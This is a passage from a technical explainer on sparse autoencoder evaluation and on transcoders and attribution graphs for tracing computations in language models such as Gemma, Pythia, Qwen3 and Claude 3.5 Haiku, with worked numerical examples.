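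The scores catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to the word "the" in legal documents, and its label is just "the word 'the'". The label does well at fuzzing because it picks out the right tokens, but badly at detection because almost every excerpt contains "the", including those from non-legal documents. When people rated the labels of 81 latents, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

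A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues also score labels by altering the latent and testing whether the label matches the change in the model's output.

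### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

One latent that Paulo and colleagues labelled is active on excerpts containing "will return to", "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". Its label describes movement or change, often a return or reversal. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the strongest 30 per cent of its activations all fell on the word "return" and the weaker ones on other words. A language model given only the strongest examples would probably label it "the word 'return'".

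Suppose we test this label on the 100 excerpts that activate the latent most strongly and 100 random ones that don't activate it, two of which contain "return". The label is correct for 198 of the 200, or 99 per cent. If we instead take the 100 activating excerpts evenly from the whole range of activation strengths, the label is correct for 98 of the non-activating excerpts but only 30 of the activating ones, or 64 per cent of the total.

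Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they tested labels for over 500 latents across the full range of activation strengths. Labels written from the top examples were better at rejecting excerpts that didn't activate the latent than labels written from a broader sample, some of which were too vague to be useful. But the accuracy of the top-example labels fell further on weak activations. Using only top examples to both write and test a label hides this drop in accuracy. It is better to score the label separately at each level of strength and rely on it only at the levels where it works. As with probes, a high score on a balanced test can hide many false alarms if the latent is rarely active.

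### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when irrelevant details of the test change. They scored about 250 latents at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the score depends on the test. These are the results for Pythia 160M, a small language model:

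| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Language model writing the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A latent's score may change for a real reason when the collection of texts changes, since a latent for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. Drawing a new random sample from the same collection should make no difference, but it changed the scores of individual latents almost completely. Fuzzing scores also depended heavily on the label's wording, which is a reason not to rely on fuzzing alone, even though it agrees with human ratings. Each collection had only 320,000 tokens, compared with Paulo and colleagues' 10 million, so larger tests may be more repeatable.

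Averages over many latents were steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten best-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks latents by their scores should therefore score them on several samples first. Small differences between SAE designs are also hard to interpret. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent.

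### Splitting and absorption

A well-labelled latent can still cover only part of a concept. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This splitting does little harm if the researcher notices it, but a detector built on only one of the three latents will miss base64 text that activates only the other two.

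*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a procedure for finding all the latents that a concept is split across. The procedure trains a classifier on the single latent that best predicts the concept, then on the best two, and so on. Each added latent counts as part of the group if it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than a set margin. The researcher can then use the group as one detector for the concept.

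Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent keeps its label but doesn't activate on some of the words the label covers. Bussmann and colleagues' latent for female words didn't activate on "Lily", and a latent for "starts with L" may similarly fail to activate on "lion".

In a two-dimensional example, let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with L" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about lions. The activation for "lion" is then (1, 1), and the activation for "lamp", if we ignore what is specific to lamps, is (1, 0). An SAE with the correct directions needs two active latents for "lion". But if the lion latent's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild (1, 1) alone, with a strength of 1.41. The letter latent must then be off for "lion", and a reading vector of (1, −1) does this, giving 0 for "lion" and 1 for "lamp". Both solutions reconstruct both activations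 perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent for "lion".

Ablating the lion latent now removes the information that "lion" starts with L, but ablating the letter latent does not. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which defined this fault, describes a real case in which the absorbing latent affected the model's use of the first letter while the letter latent was inactive.

To test for absorption, *SAEBench* collects words that a linear probe for the letter classifies correctly but the letter latents miss. A word counts as absorbed if another latent is active on it, points in a similar direction to the probe and contributes substantially to the probe's score. In the example above, the lion latent's cosine similarity with the letter direction is 0.71.

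*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that the letter latents of ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 were active on only 9 to 70 per cent of the words they should have covered. No other latent had absorbed the missing words, so the simpler explanation is that these SAEs had no latent for the letter.

Absorption increased as SAEs became wider and sparser, so a narrower dictionary or a higher L0 should reduce it. But tuning these settings alone doesn't remove it, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs in *A is for Absorption* matched a probe at identifying first letters. Bussmann and colleagues' nested training reduced absorption much further.

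### Hedging between correlated concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the term hedging for the mixtures that form when a dictionary is too narrow. A low L0 has a similar effect, but hedging comes from having too few latents in the whole dictionary.

Suppose concept A has direction (1, 0) and concept B has direction (0, 1), both with strength 1. B is present in a quarter of the texts that contain A, and in no others. If the SAE has only one latent for both concepts, pointing it along A gives an average squared error of 0.25. Tilting it 17 degrees towards B, to (0.957, 0.290), lowers the error to 0.174, so training favours the tilt.

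The tilted latent has a strength of 1.25 when both concepts are present and 0.96 when only A is. It still fires, at 0.29, on a new text that contains only B. This is one way a label can fit the strong activations but fail on the weak ones. One test is to collect texts that contain each concept without the other and see whether the latent fires on both kinds.

A wider dictionary can give B its own latent, but widening also tends to increase absorption, so a researcher can't fix both hedging and absorption by changing the width. Nested training may have a similar drawback, since the first groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow dictionaries, and training favors hedging in them for the same reason.

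### Different seeds, different latents

If latents correspond to something in the model, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should learn them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the directions as similar as possible overall, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

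In Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared latents had very good labels. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.87, although the latent paired with it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

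Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. Under their looser rule, which compares only decoder directions, 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs.

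The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. About 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

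The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied nearly the same part of activation space each time. A likely reason is that many concepts can share a few dimensions, and an SAE can divide those dimensions into directions in many equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 concepts had unrelated directions and another 20 shared a single plane. SAEs found the 80 again almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

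Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An L1 penalty nearly eliminates them, with only 0.3 per cent unstable at an L0 of 62, but that SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a Top-K SAE with a similar L0. Another remedy is to pool the latents from several runs, keep the ones that recur most often, and use them as the starting point for a new SAE. This gave stable latents with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but it requires training several SAEs to get one.

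A latent can be stable across runs and still be wrong. If L0 is too low, training rewards every run for mixing concepts that occur together, so the runs may all learn the same mixture. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents in Top-K SAEs rose from 5 to 12 per cent as L0 rose from 32 to 80. Choosing L0 for stability alone would therefore favour the low values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found to produce wrong latents.

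### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs for GPT-2 by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the new latent adds information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicates it.

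In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE made larger errors on text that activated it. So smaller SAEs leave things out. But some latents in a larger SAE combine several from a smaller one, so the larger SAE isn't just the smaller one with additions. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger SAE's description is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

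Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second SAE broke the direction for "Albert Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

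The parts are informative, but they explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein, and a model trained on a great deal of text about him might store him as a separate concept. Most of the latents in Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs also reappeared in the larger ones, so not everything changes with size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. A conclusion that depends on one latent is much safer if it also holds at another width.

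### Random baselines and untrained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well SAEs score when they can't learn properly. They trained one kind with the decoder directions fixed at random, one with the encoder fixed at random, and one in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

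| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single latent classifies texts by properties such as topic or sentiment. For the editing score, Korznikov and colleagues swapped latents to try to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. They also scored labels by detection. The SAE with its decoder kept near random averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

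Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In their significance tests, across three layers in two models, trained SAEs did better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing.

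The baseline with the highest scores is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction of a concept learned in training, which is very high in 2,304 dimensions. The baseline's encoder can also learn, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what detection measures. When the encoder was fixed at random values, only about 30 per cent of latents had labels scoring above 0.7.

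The criticism of the usual measures still holds despite these objections. Single-latent accuracy hardly changed when the decoder directions were random, partly because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, rather than of SAEs themselves, and recommend reporting how much every new SAE design outperforms the three baselines.

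Another check is to train an SAE on an untrained network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that the latents of such SAEs also get plausible labels. They repeated the test with an untrained GPT-2, and detection scores were again high. High scores are possible because an untrained network's activations still depend on the words in its input, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label. But the share of stable latents fell sharply. Retraining with new seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which the labels could not do reliably.

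### A benchmark with known concepts

Nobody has a true list of a real model's concepts to compare with the latents. SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, instead uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. Each activation is a sum of concept directions, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. The data also include several complications found in language. Some concepts are present in up to 40 per cent of examples and others in as few as 0.05 per cent. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a concept such as "dog" can be present only if "animal" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be present.

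Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They treated each latent as a detector for the concept whose direction it matched best. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The probes covered the 4,096 most common concepts, and each probe had its own tuned threshold. The SAE's score is an average over only the concepts its latents matched, and a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. These differences may explain some of the gap. But at least three-quarters of the concepts had no latent of their own, and the SAE's F1 score doesn't count them as failures.

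Designs other than matching pursuit could also reconstruct better without finding better concepts. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the concepts more correlated, most designs explained more of the variance but detected concepts slightly less well, as expected from hedging. When they made the strengths of concepts vary more, the latents' directions became more accurate, but the latents became worse at detecting when a concept was present, because weak occurrences were hard to tell from interference.

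Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, almost all common ones. Top-K recovered 43 per cent. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) also found imperfect recovery in a small language model with known units, where the closest SAE directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true ones.

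It is less clear which design is best. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own settings, Top-K SAEs came first, with an average similarity to the true directions of 0.825 at an L0 of 100, and Matryoshka SAEs came last, with 0.375. They used a different measure and different training settings, so the rankings don't directly contradict each other, but neither ranking alone is a good basis for choosing a design.

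### What firing and silence allow one to claim

When a latent fires, it directly shows only that the activation passed the threshold of one encoder unit. To claim that the latent's concept is present, a researcher needs to know how often the label is right when the latent fires that strongly in text like the text under study. One can estimate this by sampling ordinary passages where the latent fires about as strongly and counting how many contain the concept. If most do, the activation very probably contains information about the concept. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

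The value of silence depends on recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. By Bayes' rule,

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model's answer is deceptive, and the latent for deception does not fire. If the latent has a recall of 50 per cent and hardly ever fires on non-deceptive answers, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. With a recall of 95 per cent, it falls to about 0.6 per cent.

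Measuring recall requires labelled examples of the concept, including the cases that another latent is most likely to have absorbed. Anyone with enough of these examples can also train a probe. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept, recall is zero, and the lack of a firing latent doesn't change the probability that the concept is present.

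## Building a transcoder and tracing a computation with it

Even a perfect SAE latent for Texas doesn't show which earlier information activated it or how the model uses the latent next. MLP layers make this hard to trace because thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, connect a latent before the layer to one after it. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a few active units that a person can try to interpret.

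### The same network with a different target

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. If x is the input to an MLP layer and y is the layer's output, their transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises

|y − ŷ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty has practically the same equations. The difference is the first term of the loss, which for an SAE is |x − x̂|², the error in reconstructing its own input. Other activation rules, such as TopK and JumpReLU, also work for transcoders.

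The new target changes what a latent represents. In an SAE, a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction both represent the same concept at the same point in the network. A transcoder latent could respond to "Dallas" in the layer's input and add the direction for Texas to the transcoder's output, so it is more like a rule than a single concept.

### Why the connections have fixed strengths

The residual stream keeps what each layer adds to it. If latent i in one layer has strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the stream. Latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector eⱼ. At the same token, the direct contribution of i to j is therefore

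fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the text. The second is the connection strength, which we can calculate from the trained weights without running the model. For example, if dᵢ = (1, 0) and eⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), the connection strength is 0.6. When latent i has an activation of 2.0, it contributes 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 to latent j.

SAEs on either side of an MLP layer don't give such a number. Suppose one neuron in the layer computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of SAE latents for Polish surnames and sports reports. A latent after the layer takes this neuron's output as input. On a text with p = 0.8 and q = 0, the neuron is off, and a small change in p has no effect on the later latent. With q = 0.5, the neuron is on, and each unit added to p adds a unit to its output. The connection between the surname latent and the later latent is thus 0 on one text and 1 on the other.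 A real layer has thousands of neurons that switch on and off like this, so a researcher who finds that the surname latent matters on one text can't tell whether it matters on the next. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but doesn't explain what happens on any particular text.

A transcoder also has thresholds, but they are inside the latents. In the example, ReLU(p + q − 1) would itself be a latent, with a fixed connection of 1 from each source, and the researcher could see whether it was on. The only operation between one latent's output and the next latent's threshold is addition, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply before each layer.

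Fixed connections let researchers study a latent without reading the texts that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one latent in GPT-2's first layer with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all common surname endings, so the latent probably responds to Eastern European names.

In a large dictionary, however, many of the strongest connections are spurious. Millions of latents share a few thousand dimensions, so two latents that are never active together can still have vectors with a large dot product. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked the connections of 1,000 latents against about 150 million tokens of text and found that, even among the largest positive connections, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together.

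One remedy is to multiply each connection strength by the average of fᵢ over all tokens, counting fᵢ as zero wherever latent j is off. This removes the unused connections, but it also removes any connection through which one latent reliably keeps another off. A second remedy is to study a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For instance, latents for "say a number ending in 5" received input from latents for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

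### Per-layer, skip and cross-layer designs

Dunefsky and colleagues' design is a per-layer transcoder, because each layer's estimated output depends only on that layer's latents. Leaving out the biases, the estimate for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_ℓ f_ℓ

Researchers can train each layer's transcoder separately, which keeps memory needs low, but similar latents can then recur across layers. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, so information from earlier layers fades unless later layers amplify it, and each layer's transcoder needs its own latent for that amplification. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The path would have ended early if the transcoder at one of those layers had lacked a Copenhagen latent.

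A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the input:

ŷ_ℓ = W_ℓ f_ℓ + S_ℓ x_ℓ

The matrix S_ℓ has no sparsity penalty. It can reproduce the linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the latents to account for the rest. This lowers the reconstruction error at the same L0, but part of the output is then computed by a dense matrix, which has no latents for a person to label.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

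ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_{k→ℓ} fₖ, for all k ≤ ℓ

All the layers train together, with the loss

Σ_ℓ |y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ|² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c |wᵢ| fᵢ)

where wᵢ is all of latent i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong latent costs hardly more than a fairly strong one. Unlike an L1 penalty, this one therefore comes close to counting the active latents. To find the connection strength between two latents, one adds up everything the first writes before the second reads. If latent i is in layer 3 and latent j in layer 6, the strength is the dot product of eⱼ with the sum of i's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5.

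With this cross-layer design, the seven Copenhagen steps are reduced to latents in the first layer. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. But in the per-layer version, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other in turn across several layers. If the model itself works that way, the cross-layer version leaves out real steps and misrepresents the mechanism.

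Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each latent would have an average of 13.5 decoder vectors of 2,304 numbers each. With 2 million latents, the transcoder would have about 67 billion parameters, compared with about 9 billion for per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours.

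In an overview by several research groups, Lindsey and colleagues compared per-layer, skip and cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2. They gave the transcoders roughly equal numbers of parameters, which allowed 131,072 latents per layer in the per-layer design but only 32,768 in the cross-layer one. They measured how much of the influence on the model's answer they could trace back to the prompt, rather than to parts of the computation that the transcoders had failed to capture. Cross-layer transcoders did best, though the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Skip transcoders reconstructed the outputs better than ordinary per-layer ones, but the researchers could trace no more of the influence with them, possibly because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a small advantage over ordinary per-layer ones, but cross-layer transcoders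 were still ahead. A group with limited computing power therefore loses relatively little by starting with per-layer transcoders.

### From a prompt to a graph

Once every MLP layer has a transcoder, a researcher can trace how the model computes its next token for a single prompt by building an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the most likely next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to a later one.

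The first step is to build a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. By itself, this model matches the original poorly. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. With it, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text, because they had picked prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors in one layer also add up over the following layers.

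The researcher therefore adjusts the replacement model to fit the prompt. At every layer and token, the replacement model adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate as a fixed vector, called an error node. The researcher also runs the original model on the prompt, records how much each token attended to each other token and the factors by which the model rescaled the residual stream, and holds these values constant in the replacement model. After these adjustments, the replacement model matches the original exactly on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinear steps are the latents' thresholds.

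That makes it possible to calculate contributions exactly. Take the later latent from the earlier example, with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.3. Suppose two earlier latents are active. The first has a strength of 2.0 and a connection of 0.6. The second has a strength of 1.0 and the decoder direction (0, −0.5), which gives a connection of −0.4. The later latent's strength is

2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × (−0.4) − 0.3 = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

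In the graph, the later latent has an incoming edge of 1.2 from the first latent and one of −0.4 from the second. The edges add up exactly, but they don't measure the effect of removing a source. Without the first latent, the sum would be −0.7, which ReLU would turn into 0, so the later latent would lose 0.5 rather than 1.2.

Connections between different tokens run through attention. Suppose a head at the last token gives "Dallas" 30 per cent of its attention, and the head's matrices convert the decoder direction of a Dallas latent into a vector whose dot product with a later latent's encoder vector is 2.0. The connection is then 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. If the head gave "Dallas" 10 per cent on another prompt, the connection would be 0.2. Connections through attention therefore vary with the prompt, unlike those within a token, which are the same for every text.

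Researchers find all the edges into a target node at once by backpropagating gradients from that node. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did this for up to 7,500 latents per prompt, which took a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model. Much of the software is public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for tracing open models and a website for exploring the graphs.

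Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues first take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. For the latent above, the two edges become 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. If that latent accounts for 40 per cent of the input to "Austin", the first source has an influence of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 along this path, and the second has 0.1. If A is the matrix of all these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

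A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer. Then, among the edges that remain, they keep those that account for about 98 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. The threshold is a matter of judgement. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and one of 80 per cent left 55. Pruning also affects how to train the transcoders. In the multi-group overview, Lindsey and colleagues got the best results by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as they wanted in the final graph, then pruning the rest.

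The researcher then labels the remaining latents and groups those that play the same role. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three latents as one group, which they call a supernode. They grouped latents by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a later automatic method that groups latents by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two prompts about capitals, it worked better than grouping by geometry.

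The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researcher changes a group of latents in the original and observes the downstream effects. Cross-layer latents write to many layers, and adding the change at every layer could count it twice, because the altered output of one layer also alters what the next layer computes. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there.

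Suppose the graph shows that latent A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. With this method, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. A change in C and the answer is stronger evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero changed the answer too little. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of which way a group of latents can push the model than of how much the group normally contributes.

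### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to trace the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas latents and this group both activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, as in Gemma 2 2B.

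When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became weaker, but the latents that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-promoting latents instead, the output was no longer a capital. For the strongest test, they traced the same question about Oakland and found latents for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento".

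If the model had relied only on the shortcut, this swap should not have changed the answer, because the prompt still said Dallas. The Texas step therefore exists and can determine the answer. It is less clear how much the shortcut contributes in normal use, because the researchers chose the intervention's strength to make the answer change. Some swaps, to places that were not US states, needed a stronger intervention.

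Ameisen and colleagues got a less expected result when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main routes. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough estimate and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92. The two routes are evidently separate, but the researchers couldn't predict from the graph exactly how the last digit would change. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

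The latent for 6 + 9 was also active in lists of academic references, where the model was predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the latent for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. It would have been hard to guess that the model uses the same step for sums and citations, so a researcher would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

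A single latent could not have detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's value is a term that depends on the first number plus a term that depends on the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the latent would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The transcoder therefore needs intermediate latents for particular pairs of digits, which helps explain why it produces lookup tables whatever method the model uses.

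### Planning ahead

A language model produces one token at a time, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan some rhymes before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose each rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents there also changed the words that led up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers switched on a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacked some of the latents.

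Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To count as planning, a model must have a representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word, and the representation must also cause the model to write text that leads up to it. The second requirement rules out cases where a probe can predict the next few words only because they are predictable.

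In the simplest test, each model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but to choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but the two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The graphs contained latents for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into latents that promote "a" or "an".

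To test these latents, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Setting them to zero made the models worse at producing "an". Multiplying them made the models much better at it, even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while multiplying random latents didn't help. Neither change to the original latents had much effect on "a", which the models produce by default.

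This could also happen if the direction for "accountant" simply lay close to the direction for the token "an", because strengthening one would then directly promote the other. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other latents frozen. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning latents now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through the intermediate latents for "a" and "an", as the graph predicted. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it would need no plan. However, Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number hardly form a unit.

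The models planned much less in poetry. The largest completed about 60 per cent of couplets with a proper rhyme. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for its rhyme sound and activated those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so the first condition held. To test the second, Hanna and Ameisen took the second line written under this intervention and the one the model would otherwise have written, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both lines while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce one after either line, so it had probably not chosen the earlier words of the steered line to lead to the new rhyme.

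A later study found no sign of planning at the line break in even smaller models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used public cross-layer transcoders to test four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Switching on a latent for a rhyming word changed the rhyme only at or just before the end of the prompt, where the model was about to produce it. At the line break, the same kind of intervention usually made the word appear at the start of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged.

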